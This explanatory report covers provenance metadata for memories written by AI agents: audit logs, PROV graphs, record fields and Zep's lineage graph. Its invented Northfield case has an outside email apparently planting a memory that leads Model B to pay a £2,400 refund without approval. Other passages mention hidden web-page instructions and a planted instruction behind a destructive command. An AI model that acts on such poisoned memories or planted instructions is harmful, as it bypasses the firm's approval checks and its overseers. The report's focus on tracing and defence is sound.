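# Provenance metadata for memories written by AI systems

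## What AI-written memories and provenance records are

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can call tools, read files and work through a task over many steps. A model on its own keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers give agents a memory, which here means text outside the model that an agent writes in one session and can read in a later one. *Using agent memory*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists user preferences, project conventions and earlier mistakes among the things agents carry forward this way.

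Provenance metadata is information about where an AI-written memory came from. It can include an identifier, the name of the model that wrote the text, the event that caused the model to write it, and links to the sources. These details matter because a model wrote the text, and another model may act on it before a person reads it.

### How an agent's memory works

Writing and using a memory takes four steps:

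1. A model reads some material, such as a conversation, a batch of emails or the output of a tool.
2. The model writes a short text about it.
3. The software around the model stores that text.
4. In a later session the software puts the text into the prompt, and whichever model is running then works from it.

Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a simple version of this. When a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic's service adds an instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) telling Claude to look through its memory directory before doing anything else and to record progress as it works. Claude sends requests to create or edit files, and the developer's application carries them out on storage the developer controls. In a later session, Claude requests a list of the files and opens the ones that look relevant. In Anthropic's worked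 example, an assistant helping with a customer-service ticket finds a file of service guidelines and a file of refund policies, then opens the guidelines and uses them to offer help. The command that creates a file takes only a path and the text, so there is no note of who wrote the file and from what unless the developer adds one.

In that design, the agent takes notes as it works. Newer systems also write memories in bulk afterwards. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes over past sessions and revises the memories, either automatically or after a person has reviewed the changes. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, each job takes an existing memory store and 1 to 100 session transcripts. A model chosen by the developer then merges duplicates, replaces stale entries and adds new insights. The result goes into a new store by default,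 but developers can have it written to the existing one instead.

ChatGPT has moved in the same direction. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT began saving notes during conversations in April 2024, usually because the user had asked it to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws memories from many chats at once, and in 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around that process.

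The origin of a memory is lost at the second step, because a model that summarises writes a new sentence, which may match no source. If the software had copied a sentence from an email, anyone could find the email by searching for that sentence. OpenAI gives an example, though not as a warning, in which ChatGPT can revise "You're going to Singapore in July" into "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The system infers the second sentence from an earlier remark and the passage of time, so the user may never have written it. If the user cancelled the trip without mentioning it, the memory is false and no message contains the error.

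Besides summarising, agents merge observations, infer preferences and turn failures into general lessons when they write memories, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do. They conclude that a system has to record sources when it writes a memory, because a later check on a memory without them can examine only its wording. Some of that wording may not come from any source. *LMLineage* (2026), a tool that estimates the origin of each sentence an agent produces, attributed 72% of one sentence in a captured session to the user's prompt and 28% to the model's own knowledge.

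Products differ in how much of a memory's origin they keep. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports that Supermemory keeps the piece of source text behind each memory, that MemGPT keeps only a raw log, and that Mastra destructively rewrites its log of observations and keeps no provenance after that. The makers of a competing system wrote this comparison, so they probably drew the contrasts sharply. Anthropic's dreaming jobs keep an intermediate amount of provenance. The job's record lists the input store, the sessions and the model once for the entire run. A developer can see that a store of perhaps hundreds of memories came from dozens of sessions, but has to search the job's transcript for the session behind any one memory.

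### An invented example: the Northfield refund

The following case is invented, including the companies in it. A firm runs a support assistant, and every night a language model, Model A, summarises the day's emails into memories. One night the batch contains three emails that bear on refunds:

- An account manager writes that Northfield Ltd is a valued customer and should get its refunds quickly.
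- The finance team writes that small refunds no longer need a manager's approval.
- Someone outside the company writes that, "as agreed", refunds to Northfield now skip the approval step.

A firm's assistant runs on Model A, which stores this memory: "Northfield Ltd may be refunded without approval." Some weeks later, after the firm has switched the assistant to Model B, Northfield asks for £2,400 back. The software retrieves the memory into Model B's prompt, and because of it Model B pays the refund without asking anyone.

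When the finance team notices, it has only a seven-word memory to go on at first. That memory could have come from the outside email, which would make this a fraud, or from Model A carelessly merging the two internal emails, which would make it a mistake with no attacker involved. The team can't tell which happened from the text of the memory, and neither can Model B, which never read the emails.

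### Provenance, lineage, trace and audit log

Four kinds of record could help the finance team, and people often use their names loosely. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, gives the broadest definition. Its *PROV-DM* (2013) defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a thing. Not all metadata is provenance. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of an image's size, which is metadata about the image but not part of its provenance.

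| Term | What it holds | In the Northfield case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit log | Each change to the memory store, with its time and who or what made it | The nightly session created the memory at a certain time |
| Trace | The events of one agent run, in order | One trace for the nightly summary, another for the refund |
| Lineage | The chain of sources and earlier memories from which a memory descends | The emails behind the memory |
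| Provenance | The lineage, together with the process and whoever was responsible | The emails, the nightly summary and Model A |

An audit log records changes to the memory store. In the one that Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes, every change to a memory adds an entry showing whether the memory was created, modified or deleted, and which person, access key, service account or session made the change. When an agent makes the change, the entry names the session, and the documentation refers readers to the session's record "for further provenance". Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says customers can use this log to find which agent and session a memory came from. That claim is fair, but the log would lead the finance team only to the nightly summary, not to any particular email.

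To get further they need the trace of that night's run, which would contain all three emails and the text Model A produced. But a trace covers a single run, and two runs, weeks apart, are involved here. Someone has to join the two traces, which is easy if both contain the same identifier for the memory and laborious if they don't. Wang and colleagues stress that even within one run, one step following another does not establish that the later step depended on the earlier one. They reserve the word "provenance" for a structure that also records the relations between events, such as a graph showing "what depended on what", whereas a log records only what happened.

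### The example as a PROV graph

The usual vocabulary for such graphs is PROV, which W3C published in April 2013, long before language-model agents. It has three core concepts. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a chart or an email. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software. The term is broader than "AI agent", and Model A counts as an agent because it wrote the memory.

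PROV's core has seven relations, all named in the past tense because they describe what has already happened, and four of them are enough for most purposes here:

- An entity *was generated by* an activity that brought it into existence.
- An activity *used* an entity that already existed.
- One entity *was derived from* another if its content or existence is at least partly due to the other.
- An entity *was attributed to* an agent, which is shorthand for saying that the agent was responsible for the activity that generated it.

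The last of these, attribution, is a statement about responsibility. Language model researchers also use "attribution" to mean an estimate of which inputs shaped an output.

W3C illustrates the scheme with a blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. Its provenance leads her back through the drawing of the chart to a step that grouped the data by region, then to a government dataset and a list of regions, and to Derek, who did the work on behalf of a chart-making company. Betty learns where an error could have entered and whom to ask. In the same notation, with some optional details left out, the Northfield case looks like this:

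```
entity(email1)              // account manager
entity(email2)              // finance team
entity(email3)              // from outside the company
entity(memory)              // "Northfield Ltd may be refunded..."
entity(payment)
activity(nightlySummary)
activity(refundRun)
agent(modelA)
agent(modelB)

used(nightlySummary, email1, -)
used(nightlySummary, email2, -)
used(nightlySummary, email3, -)
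wasGeneratedBy(memory, nightlySummary, -)
wasAttributedTo(memory, modelA)

used(refundRun, memory, -)
wasGeneratedBy(payment, refundRun, -)
wasAttributedTo(payment, modelB)

wasDerivedFrom(memory, email3)
wasDerivedFrom(payment, memory)
```

The arrows in this graph point from later things to earlier ones. An investigator can follow them from the payment back to the refund run, the memory, the nightly summary and the three emails. The investigator can also start at the outside email and go against the arrows to find everything that might depend on it, which the firm needs to know once it decides the email was false.

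The last two lines, which record derivation, are harder to establish than the rest. The software that runs the assistant can log every "used" and "was generated by" as it happens, because it supplies the emails and receives the memory. But W3C states that use and generation are necessary but not sufficient for derivation, since the earlier entity must also have had some influence on the later one. It gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, so the picture does not derive from that paint even though the painter used it. The standard does not specify how to determine whether one entity influenced another.

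With an ordinary program that gap is often small, because a developer can read the code and see which columns of a table went into a chart. Nobody can inspect Model A in the same way to see which of three emails it drew on. The line deriving the memory from the third email is therefore an inference that may be wrong, yet it looks exactly like the lines that the software logged. Wang and colleagues propose marking each link as logged by software, inferred afterwards by a person or another model, or declared by the agent when it cited its own source. They rank declared links as the weakest, because a model can cite a passage it did not use.

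### What the records are for

Vendors and researchers claim three uses for these records. One is debugging, or finding the step where something went wrong. *LMLineage* includes two demonstrations. In one, an agent has run a destructive command, and clicking the offending sentence in its output leads to the planted instruction in a fragment of a web page. In the other, an agent has summarised a day's session into memory, and the tool finds that several sentences of the draft came from the system prompt. The agent receives that prompt every time, so a developer can delete those sentences without losing anything the user said. Both demonstrations are selected examples, and there is no quantitative test yet.

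Provenance records can also be used to repair the store by tracing lineage. If a source turns out to be false, out of date or private, anything derived from it needs attention too. Wang and colleagues argue that recorded links would let a system find the affected memories, claims and actions without treating the whole history as suspect. For Northfield, that would mean finding any later memory that Model A or Model B built on the first one.

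The most ambitious claim made for provenance is that it explains later behaviour, since a record can show that a model had a memory without showing that the memory affected what the model did. ChatGPT now shows "Sources" beneath some answers, such as a past chat, a saved memory or a connected email that contributed to personalising the reply. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says these "may not show every factor that shaped a response". In the invented case, the memory caused the payment by stipulation. A real investigator would know only that the memory was in Model B's prompt at the time of the payment, and might reasonably wonder whether Model B would have paid a valued customer anyway.

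Evidence for the three uses is piecemeal so far. Wang and colleagues catalogued benchmarks for agents and found none that evaluates the complete chain of provenance. People who work on agent memory meanwhile disagree about how much to record and what it is good for, and their positions come down to four views:

- A few fields on each memory, naming its writer, its trigger and its sources, are enough for most of what developers need.
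- Because agents build memories out of other memories, a system has to keep the whole lineage as a graph.
- Records need cryptographic protection and must be able to block an action, a position that *MemLineage* (2026) develops as a defence against attackers who plant false memories.
- Even a complete and honest record establishes only what a model received and produced, and so does not explain why it acted as it did.

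## The view that a few fields on each memory are enough

People who build memory systems tend to favour a short list of fields because the values are easy to save when a memory is written and hard to recover later. When a model writes a memory, the software around it already has the sources, the time, the name of the job and the name of the model. Saving them takes a few lines of code and about a kilobyte per memory. Without them, an investigator has to work backwards from the memory's wording after the run is over. For the Northfield memory, a search for emails that resemble "may be refunded without approval" would return all three candidates, because all three are about refunds, and probably some older emails too.

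Recording a memory's sources in separate fields is safer than having the model mention them in the text, because agents keep rewriting their own memories. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It warns that merging memories can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, while the summary still does well on tests of recall. Ordinary software can copy a field unchanged through such a merge.

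*MEMOS* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a "memory operating system" whose design fits the case for a short list of fields. The system would manage a model's memories much as a computer's operating system manages files, storing each memory in a unit called a MemCube. Whenever software creates or changes a memory, a set of commands called the Provenance API attaches the event that triggered the change, the surrounding context, the model's identifier and links to outside material. Each memory also has a provenance ID that stays with it for as long as it exists. Li and colleagues expect these fields to help with debugging, access control and tracing lineage. The benchmark results at the front of the paper measure how well a model answers questions about long conversations, not how well the fields serve those purposes.

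Wang and colleagues ask for a slightly longer list of fields on each write: the type of source, a timestamp, the agent that made the write, the supporting evidence, the operation that turned the evidence into a memory, a confidence level and the history of updates.

### A full record for the Northfield memory

Suppose the nightly batch held 40 emails, only three of which concerned refunds, and the firm's software saved this record:

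```
{
  "provenance_id": "mem-7f3a",
  "version": 1,
  "text": "Northfield Ltd may be refunded without approval.",
  "kind": "inferred",
  "writer_model": "model-a",
  "trigger": "schedule: nightly email summary",
  "created_at": "2026-03-04T02:00:41Z",
  "session_id": "nightly-2026-03-04",
  "trace_id": "91c2e07b",
  "inputs": "batch-2026-03-03 (40 emails)",
  "links": [
    { "ref": "email-0311", "from": "account manager",
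      "sent_at": "2026-03-03T09:12Z",
      "span": [40, 106], "sha256": "5e0c..." },
    { "ref": "email-0318", "from": "finance team",
      "sent_at": "2026-03-03T11:40Z",
      "span": [88, 137], "sha256": "b714..." },
    { "ref": "email-0326", "from": "outside the company",
      "sent_at": "2026-03-03T16:05Z",
      "span": [214, 273], "sha256": "09fd..." }
  ]
}
```

The software filled in most of this record automatically. It could not determine which of the 40 emails the sentence was based on, so it prompted Model A to cite the relevant passages and label the type of memory. The `inputs` line is therefore a log entry, while the choice of three links and the word "inferred" are Model A's own report.

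### The provenance ID

The nightly trace and the refund trace share the provenance ID, which makes them easy to join. If the firm logs each retrieval, the finance team can also use `mem-7f3a` to list every other run that retrieved the memory.

The ID has to stay the same when a memory is edited or moved, so a file path or a hash won't work. A path such as `customers/northfield` changes when someone reorganises the folders. If an agent deletes the file and later writes a new one in the same place, two unrelated memories share an ID. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, changes with every edit and is the same for identical memories from different sources.

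An ID that survives edits identifies the memory but not its wording on a given day. Model B acted on whichever version was current when Northfield asked for its refund, so the log of the refund run also needs the version number. Merges are harder to track because they combine two memories into one. If the merged memory keeps only one of the old IDs, an investigator will find the history of that memory and may not realise that the other existed.

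### The trigger

A good trigger value identifies one event, such as "user request, message 48" or "schedule: nightly email summary". From the second value, the finance team can tell that a scheduled job wrote the memory and no employee asked for it, so the team should look at what went into the job. If an employee had asked for it, the obvious next step would be to talk to that employee. A value like "system" or "agent" would not help the team choose between these steps.

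Even a specific trigger may describe only the last step before the write. If an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction to remember something and then calls its save command, the log will show a command from the agent, even though the page caused it. Wang and colleagues distinguish triggers that can be logged from triggers that have to be inferred. When the software itself starts a step in response to an event, it can log the trigger as a fact. In other cases, naming a trigger means claiming that the step would not have happened without it, and someone has to infer that, for instance by running the agent again with the suspected cause removed. Triggers are easy to log for scheduled jobs, but all the memories from one night then have the same trigger, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

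### Links, hashes and spans

If the source is an email in an archive that nobody can edit, the link can simply be the message's identifier. But many sources change. Suppose the finance team had announced its rule on an intranet page, and a month later someone added a limit of £200. The link would open the amended page, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that Model A had ignored the limit.

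A content hash guards against this mistake. The software runs the source text through a function such as SHA-256, whose output will almost certainly change if even one character of the text changes. Later, the investigator hashes the current page and compares the two results. A mismatch shows that the page has changed, but not how, because nobody can turn a hash back into the text. To recover the old wording, the firm needs a saved copy of what Model A read, which raises storage and privacy problems that a hash mostly avoids.

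The hash should cover the text the model received, not the raw page. Otherwise a rotating advert or visitor counter will produce a mismatch within the hour, and investigators will learn to ignore mismatches.

Links to whole documents are also slow to check. If the source is a 40-page contract, a reader who follows the link still has to find the relevant passage. A character span records where that passage starts and ends. SurrealDB's *Provenance and traceability*, which documents the database company's memory product, describes spans that let an interface jump to the quotation. The citation is then part of the stored data, so nobody has to ask a model afterwards where a claim came from.

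In the Northfield record, the span covers the words "small refunds no longer need a manager's approval" in the finance email. Anyone who reads them next to the memory will notice within seconds that the memory omits "small". With only a link to the email, they would probably still notice, but they might not if the source were a long policy document.

If someone adds a paragraph at the top of a page, positions 88 to 137 point at different words, so a span on a page that can change needs a saved copy beside it. A span can also be too narrow. If the next sentence of the finance email defined "small", the stored passage leaves out that definition. Someone or something also has to choose the positions. A program can confirm that the cited words exist where the record places them, which catches invented quotations, but it can't confirm that those words shaped the memory.

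### Timestamps, sessions and traces

A memory usually needs more than one timestamp. The finance team can use the creation time to work out which refunds a memory could have affected, since a memory written at 02:00 on 4 March cannot have caused a payment on 3 March. The time of the source and the date from which a statement holds are separate facts. For example, finance might announce in March a rule that starts in April. SurrealDB has fields for all three.

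Software most often ruins a timestamp by overwriting it. Li and colleagues describe a MemCube's timestamp as the time of its creation or last update, and a single field used for both loses the creation date at the first edit. A bulk import can also erase creation dates by stamping thousands of old memories with the date of the import.

The team can use the session ID and trace ID to look up the run that produced the memory. In trace `91c2e07b`, they may find that Model A also dropped qualifying words from other memories that night, which would make an honest mistake more plausible.

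A memory drawn from a conversation involves two sessions: the one in which the user says something, and the one in which a background job turns it into a memory. It is easy to record the wrong one. SurrealDB's session field refers to the conversation, while Anthropic's dreaming jobs list their conversations only for the job as a whole. Both session IDs are worth having, but an ID is no use if the firm deletes the trace it points to before anyone needs it.

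### The kind of memory

Wang and colleagues want memory systems to distinguish four kinds of memory. For Northfield they would look like this:

- A raw observation is the finance email itself, stored word for word.
- An extracted fact restates one source: "Finance no longer requires a manager's approval for small refunds."
- An inferred memory goes beyond what any source states, as "Northfield Ltd may be refunded without approval" does.
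- A revised memory replaces an earlier one, perhaps with "Northfield Ltd may be refunded up to £200 without approval."

The label helps a reader decide how much checking a memory needs. A reader can check an extracted fact against one passage, but for an inferred one must judge whether the conclusion follows. "Inferred" should be a warning on a permission to pay out money, but Model B could have acted on it only if the software had included the label in the prompt with the memory's text.

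This label is the least dependable field in the record because the writer usually has to supply it. A model that summarises an email and drops a word essential to its meaning will still mark the memory as extracted if it doesn't detect the omission. The list is also flawed because "revised" describes a memory's history, while the other three labels describe its relation to the sources. A revised memory may also be extracted or inferred, and a single field can't record both facts, so history and relation to the sources should have separate fields.

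Some products use coarser labels. The origin field of a MemCube separates user input, external retrieval, fine-tuning and "inference extraction", but the last value doesn't distinguish extracted facts from inferred ones. The *Get Memory API* page in the documentation for OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, lists a yes-or-no field for whether inference was switched on. This field shows whether a model could have rewritten the material, but not what it did to any particular sentence.

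### What memory products store

Provenance is only a small part of the metadata in MemOS. Li and colleagues sort a MemCube's fields into three groups. Descriptive identifiers record the timestamp, the origin and the type of content, such as a fact or a user preference. Governance attributes specify who may read the memory, how long it lasts and how sensitive it is. Behavioural usage indicators track how often and how recently models have used the memory, so that the system can move heavily used memories to faster storage. This last group also includes a version chain, which logs each modification and what the memory was derived from. MemOS therefore uses more than a few fields, and its designers evidently thought a flat record was not enough for every purpose.

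SurrealDB attaches a `source` object to every record that contains a fact. The object holds the span, the session, the dates, the kind of source, a reference to the original message or document, and a trust level that ranks an administrator's documents above casual remarks. A `derived_from` field lists what a reflection or merged memory came from. If two sources conflict, SurrealDB keeps both assertions, each with its own provenance, and records the conflict as an uncertainty. It also saves separate traces for extracting facts, retrieving them and composing a response. SurrealDB has the most complete set of fields among the products described here, though this description comes from the vendor.

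Mem0, a memory service that developers can add to their agents, takes a simpler approach. According to its documentation, each entry in a memory's history has its own ID, the memory's ID, the conversation that led to the change, the new text and the type of event. Mem0 also requires creation and update times on every entry. Saving the conversation itself avoids the problem of links whose targets change, but a reader still has to find the relevant sentence. The required fields do not include the model that wrote the memory or the kind of memory.

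Google's Memory Bank, a service for developers that is separate from the memory in the Gemini app, saves an unchangeable revision whenever a memory is created or modified. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes these as a way to see what the service extracted at each step, and developers can roll a memory back to an earlier revision. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, logs two stages of creating a long-term memory: extracting key concepts from recent events, and consolidating them with memories already in the store. Those logs would help the finance team if the word "small" had survived extraction but been lost during consolidation.

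Of the tools described earlier, Claude's log of changes lets a reader trace a memory to the session it came from. ChatGPT's "Sources" cover how a reply used a memory, not how a model wrote that memory.

Hardly any of these field names match across products. A firm that moves its memories from Mem0 to SurrealDB would have to decide for itself how to convert a saved conversation into a reference and a span.

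### OpenTelemetry's conventions for memory

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report their operations. A program emits a "span" for each operation, with a start time, an end time and named attributes, and the spans from one run form a trace. These spans are unrelated to character spans. If OpenTelemetry defined shared names for the provenance of memories, different products could exchange that information.

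OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI now cover memory, but they aren't finished. The old reference page, *Gen AI*, has attributes for conversations, models and tool calls but none for memory, and it directs readers to a separate repository. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software company TrueFoundry, Boyu Wang (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to that repository in June 2026 and that they include memory operations. The project still labelled them as in development there, and by 21 August it had made no official release.

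*Memory tracing*, documentation from Latitude, which sells monitoring for agents, lists seven operations. Five apply to memories: create, update, upsert (create or update, as needed), delete and search. The other two create and delete whole stores. The only required attribute is the operation's name. Others identify the store and the record, give the number of records affected and, if the developer opts in, include the search query and the text.

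Such a span would give the finance team the memory's ID, the time of the write and a place in the nightly run's trace. It has no standard attribute for the trigger, the sources or the kind of memory. In *feat*, a draft code contribution for tracing Mem0, the developer nagkumar91 (2026) noted that the proposal had dropped the memory's type and deferred the agent and conversation IDs after comments from reviewers. The five attributes left in that draft don't entirely match the ones in Latitude's list, so the names will probably change.

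A developer can put provenance into the free-form metadata that Latitude allows on each record, but other tools can't interpret the developer's field names. Latitude also warns about two set-up mistakes: a span emitted outside the traced part of a program never joins the trace, and an unstable record ID fragments a memory's history. The conventions are a good way to log that a write happened, but for now the reasons and sources behind it have to be stored in the memory's own record.

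### How Wang and colleagues rate memory systems

Wang and colleagues rated seven memory systems on five capabilities: writing memories, retrieving them, handling conflicts, detecting stale entries and verifying a memory against its evidence. The systems were Generative Agents, Reflexion, MemoryBank, MemGPT (the research project that became Letta), LongMem, Mem0 and A-MEM. A system received a full mark for a capability only if it had an explicit, documented mechanism for it.

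All seven support writing and retrieval at least partly, but none fully supports conflict handling or verification. The only full marks in those two columns went to security tools that watch an agent from outside. Fides and NeuroTaint, which share a row and track how untrusted information spreads through a run, got full marks on both. Agent-Sentry, which checks whether sensitive commands depend on untrusted sources, got a full mark on verification and a partial one on conflict handling. These tools work out how the current run is using a memory, so they do not recover the memory's history, and they only partly detect stale entries.

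The ratings are rough, since there was no independent second coder and a documented mechanism may work badly in practice. Most of the systems are research projects from 2023 to 2025, and the table leaves out SurrealDB, whose makers say it records conflicts explicitly. Still, the pattern fits what Ding and colleagues found in their much larger collection, which has more work on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it.

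The ratings are evidence against the more optimistic version of the few-fields view, which holds that good metadata is mostly enough by itself. A system would need source links and dates to notice that a newer email contradicts an old memory, but it would also need a way to compare the two. In these seven systems, that comparison step is missing or incomplete.

### What the finance team learns from the record

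| Question | Answer from the record |
| --- | --- |
| Did an employee ask the assistant to remember this? | No, a scheduled job wrote it |
| Which emails should the team read first? | The three that Model A cited, out of 40 |
| Did the finance team's rule permit this refund? | Only if £2,400 counts as small |
| Which other refunds need checking? | Those paid after 02:00 on 4 March by runs that retrieved `mem-7f3a` |
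| Had anyone agreed to skip approval for Northfield? | Open: the account manager may know |
| Would Model A have written this without the outside email? | Open |
| Would Model B have paid without the memory? | Open |

The answer about other refunds depends on the firm's retrieval logs as well, because the record of a memory contains nothing about later use.

The record doesn't show whether this was fraud or a mistake. Model A cited all three emails, as one would expect either if the outside email misled it or if it had already drawn its conclusion from the two internal emails and cited the third because that email agreed. The most direct test would be to rerun the nightly summary without the outside email, and the record at least identifies the batch, model and trace needed for this.

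The firm can carry out much of its response without that answer. It can delete the memory, restore the approval step for Northfield, check the later refunds and ask who sent the outside email. This is a fair argument for the few-fields view. A developer usually needs to find a bad memory and limit the damage, and a kilobyte of metadata would have been enough to start doing both here.

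## The view that lineage must be kept as a graph

The Northfield record describes a memory that has not changed since Model A wrote it. But in most stores, software keeps merging, rewriting and retiring memories long after a model has written them. Zep (2026), a company that sells memory for AI agents, argues that provenance has to change along with the memories and that this requires a graph.

Zep's argument is aimed at designs that put a single `source_id` field on each fact. That works in a data warehouse, where a program copies or transforms values by fixed rules. Zep gives three reasons why it fails once a language model writes the facts:

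- A prompt can contain several sources, and a fact may draw on any subset of them.
- Software merges entities. When "J. Smith" and "John Smith" turn out to be one person, a pointer attached to either name covers only part of what the store now holds about him.
- New information overturns old facts, and a pointer to the original source gives no hint of what replaced it.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a flat record can list many sources, and the Northfield record already has three links. Each of Zep's own facts also lists the identifiers of its sources in an `episodes` field, according to Zep's *Episode metadata projection*. Following lists of parent identifiers from record to record is already traversing a graph. The main disagreement with the few-fields view is about maintaining those lists, which must be revised whenever a merge or a contradiction changes what belongs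 in them. Zep wants the memory software to make those revisions.

### How Zep builds the graph

Zep runs on Graphiti, its open-source software for building graphs, which works with three kinds of object:

- An episode is a raw source, such as a chat message, a piece of a document or a database record. Zep's *Episodes* says the system stores it word for word and keeps it after a model has extracted facts from it.
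- An entity is a person or thing that a model found in the episodes. Entities are the nodes of the graph.
- A fact is a dated statement about how two entities are related. It sits on the edge that joins them.

In Zep's main example, an agent asks about a patient and gets back "Patient has a penicillin allergy." The sentence belongs to a HAS_ALLERGY edge between a Patient node and a Penicillin node. Its sources are three episodes: an export from the patient's electronic health record, a lab report, and a message the patient typed into an intake chat. A doctor would probably trust a clinician's entry more than a passing remark, but the sentence reads the same whichever it came from.

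According to Zep's *How Graph Creation Works*, when a new episode arrives, the system extracts entities, extracts facts, dates the facts, matches the entities against those already in the graph, compares the new facts with existing ones, and updates its summaries. Each step uses a language model, so the graph costs far more than a few fields that ordinary software can fill in. In the conference talk *Citation Needed*, Zep's founder calls this kind of graph construction "really expensive" (Chalef, 2026). Zep says it has cut the inference cost by 40% in six months but doesn't give the cost itself.

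In the same talk, Chalef says that plain text files work well as memory on one person's desktop. He objects to them when many agents and users edit the same files, because it then becomes very hard to find out why a given line changed.

### A merge, a contradiction and a deletion

Zep's example has no dates, and nothing in it disproves the allergy. This report adds the dates and the allergist's letter below to show how the parts of the design work together.

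On 2 March, a patient who is signed in as J. Smith writes in the intake chat that he is allergic to penicillin and prefers to be contacted by chat. Zep stores the message as an episode and creates two facts, each listing only that episode as its source.

On 5 March the hospital's record for John Smith arrives and mentions the same allergy. A model matches "John Smith" to the existing J. Smith node, which then keeps the episodes for both names. A model also matches the allergy to the fact already in the graph, so Zep adds the health record to that fact's list instead of creating a duplicate. The lab report arrives a day later and is added to the list, which now contains the chat, the health record and the lab report.

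All of this depends on the match being right. If J. Smith and John Smith were two people, every link would still open a genuine document, but some would be about the wrong patient. Zep warns that such a merge is hard to undo, and its system favors keeping two separate nodes when the identity is unclear.

On 20 June a letter arrives from an allergist, who tested the patient on 12 June and found no penicillin allergy. Zep keeps the old fact, adds the letter to its list and gives the fact an end date. Zep's *Facts* describes four timestamps, which here would be:

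| Field | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `created_at` | When Zep created the fact | 2 March |
| `valid_at` | When Zep infers that the fact began to hold | 2 March |
| `invalid_at` | When Zep infers that it stopped holding | 12 June |
| `expired_at` | When Zep marked it as invalidated | 20 June |

Suppose a doctor avoided penicillin on 15 June on the agent's advice. The test had already come back clear, but the letter would not arrive for another five days, so the agent was using the best information it had. If the record had only one end date instead of two, an investigator might conclude that the agent had ignored the test.

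The `valid_at` date is less helpful. The patient may have believed he was allergic since childhood, but if the message gives no starting date, the field takes the message's date. Zep also cautions that these fields do not establish that a fact is true.

Finally, the patient asks the clinic to delete the intake chat. According to Zep's *Deleting Data from the Graph*, deleting an episode removes a fact only if no other episode is associated with it. The allergy fact stays because three other episodes are on its list. The preference for chat had no other source, so Zep removes it.

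### What deletion leaves behind

According to Zep, deleting an episode does not regenerate the summaries of entities that other episodes also mention. John Smith's summary could therefore still list chat as his preferred contact method after the chat and the fact taken from it have been deleted.

The other limit is that an invalidated fact stays invalidated even if someone deletes the episode that overturned it. This could be dangerous. Suppose the clinic deleted the allergist's letter because it turned out to be about another patient. The health record and the lab report would still indicate an allergy, but the graph would mark it as ended on 12 June, and an agent that read only current facts would miss it.

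The list, as documented, includes episodes that contradict a fact as well as those that support it. If the clinic deleted the chat, the health record and the lab report, the allergy fact would survive because the letter would still be on its list, even though the letter denies the allergy. Zep's post says a fact is removed when no remaining episode "supports" it, but the documented rule counts any associated episode.

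The effect of deleting an episode also depends on which software deletes it. According to an older version of Zep's deletion page, deleting an episode deletes every fact associated with it. In a copy of Graphiti's code on Glama, a website that hosts code for agent tools, the `remove_episode` function deletes a fact if the deleted episode comes first in the fact's list of episodes, even if the list includes others. Graphiti also comes with a server that lets other programs use it over a network. The developer mdproctor, in *Erasing what was extracted*, found that deleting an episode through this server left the derived facts in the graph, and stopped advertising a feature that had relied on it for complete deletion. The server code on Glama is consistent with that report, since its delete command removes only the episode.

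In the example, the intake chat is the first episode on both lists. Deleting it would have these effects:

| Software or documentation | Allergy fact | Preference for chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zep's current documentation | Stays | Deleted |
| Zep's older documentation | Deleted | Deleted |
| `remove_episode` in the copied code | Deleted | Deleted |
| Graphiti's server, as mdproctor found it | Stays | Stays |

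Later versions of the code may behave differently. Still, a clinic that relied on the statement in Zep's post that its rule "ships in Graphiti" could lose a correct allergy warning because the patient mentioned the allergy before the hospital did.

### Any verified parent, or all of them

Developers can tag an episode when they load it, for example with `verified=true`, and every fact derived from the episode then shows the tag. A fact with two verified parents and one unverified parent shows both values. Zep lets the application decide whether such a fact counts as verified, and suggests basing the decision on which mistake would be worse.

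For the penicillin allergy, missing it is the worse mistake, so one verified parent is enough. Zep says that even an unverified remark by the patient should block the prescription, which makes verification irrelevant to that decision. Zep contrasts this with a fact stating that the patient's consent to a procedure is on file. Performing the procedure without consent is the worse mistake in that case, so an agent should act only if every parent is verified.

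Zep's search can apply only the first of these rules. According to the documentation, a fact matches a filter if at least one of its episodes meets it, and the AND filters mentioned in the post require only that a single episode meet all the conditions. The same explanation appears in the notes published with Chalef's talk. To apply the rule for consent, a developer has to fetch the list of episodes and check each one in the application.

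Contradicting episodes also cause trouble here, because they pass on their tags like any others. Suppose the intake chat had been the only source for the allergy, and the allergist's verified letter later disproved it. A search for verified facts would then return the allergy, because it would have inherited the letter's tag. The result would have an end date, so a careful agent could work out what had happened.

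### Truth maintenance

Storing reasons next to conclusions is an old idea in artificial intelligence. In the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979, a reasoning program kept every belief together with its justifications. A justification could depend on the program holding some other beliefs and not holding others. A belief was "in" if at least one of its justifications was satisfied, and "out" otherwise. When a belief changed status, the system re-examined whatever depended on it.

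Beliefs that went out were kept, so they could come back. In such a system, the justification for the allergy might be "it is in the health record, and no test has ruled it out". The allergist's letter would put the belief out, but removing that letter, which was misfiled, would restore it. According to Zep, its graph records which episode invalidated a fact, so it seems to hold the information needed to restore the fact if that episode is removed, but the documented behaviour is to leave the fact invalidated.

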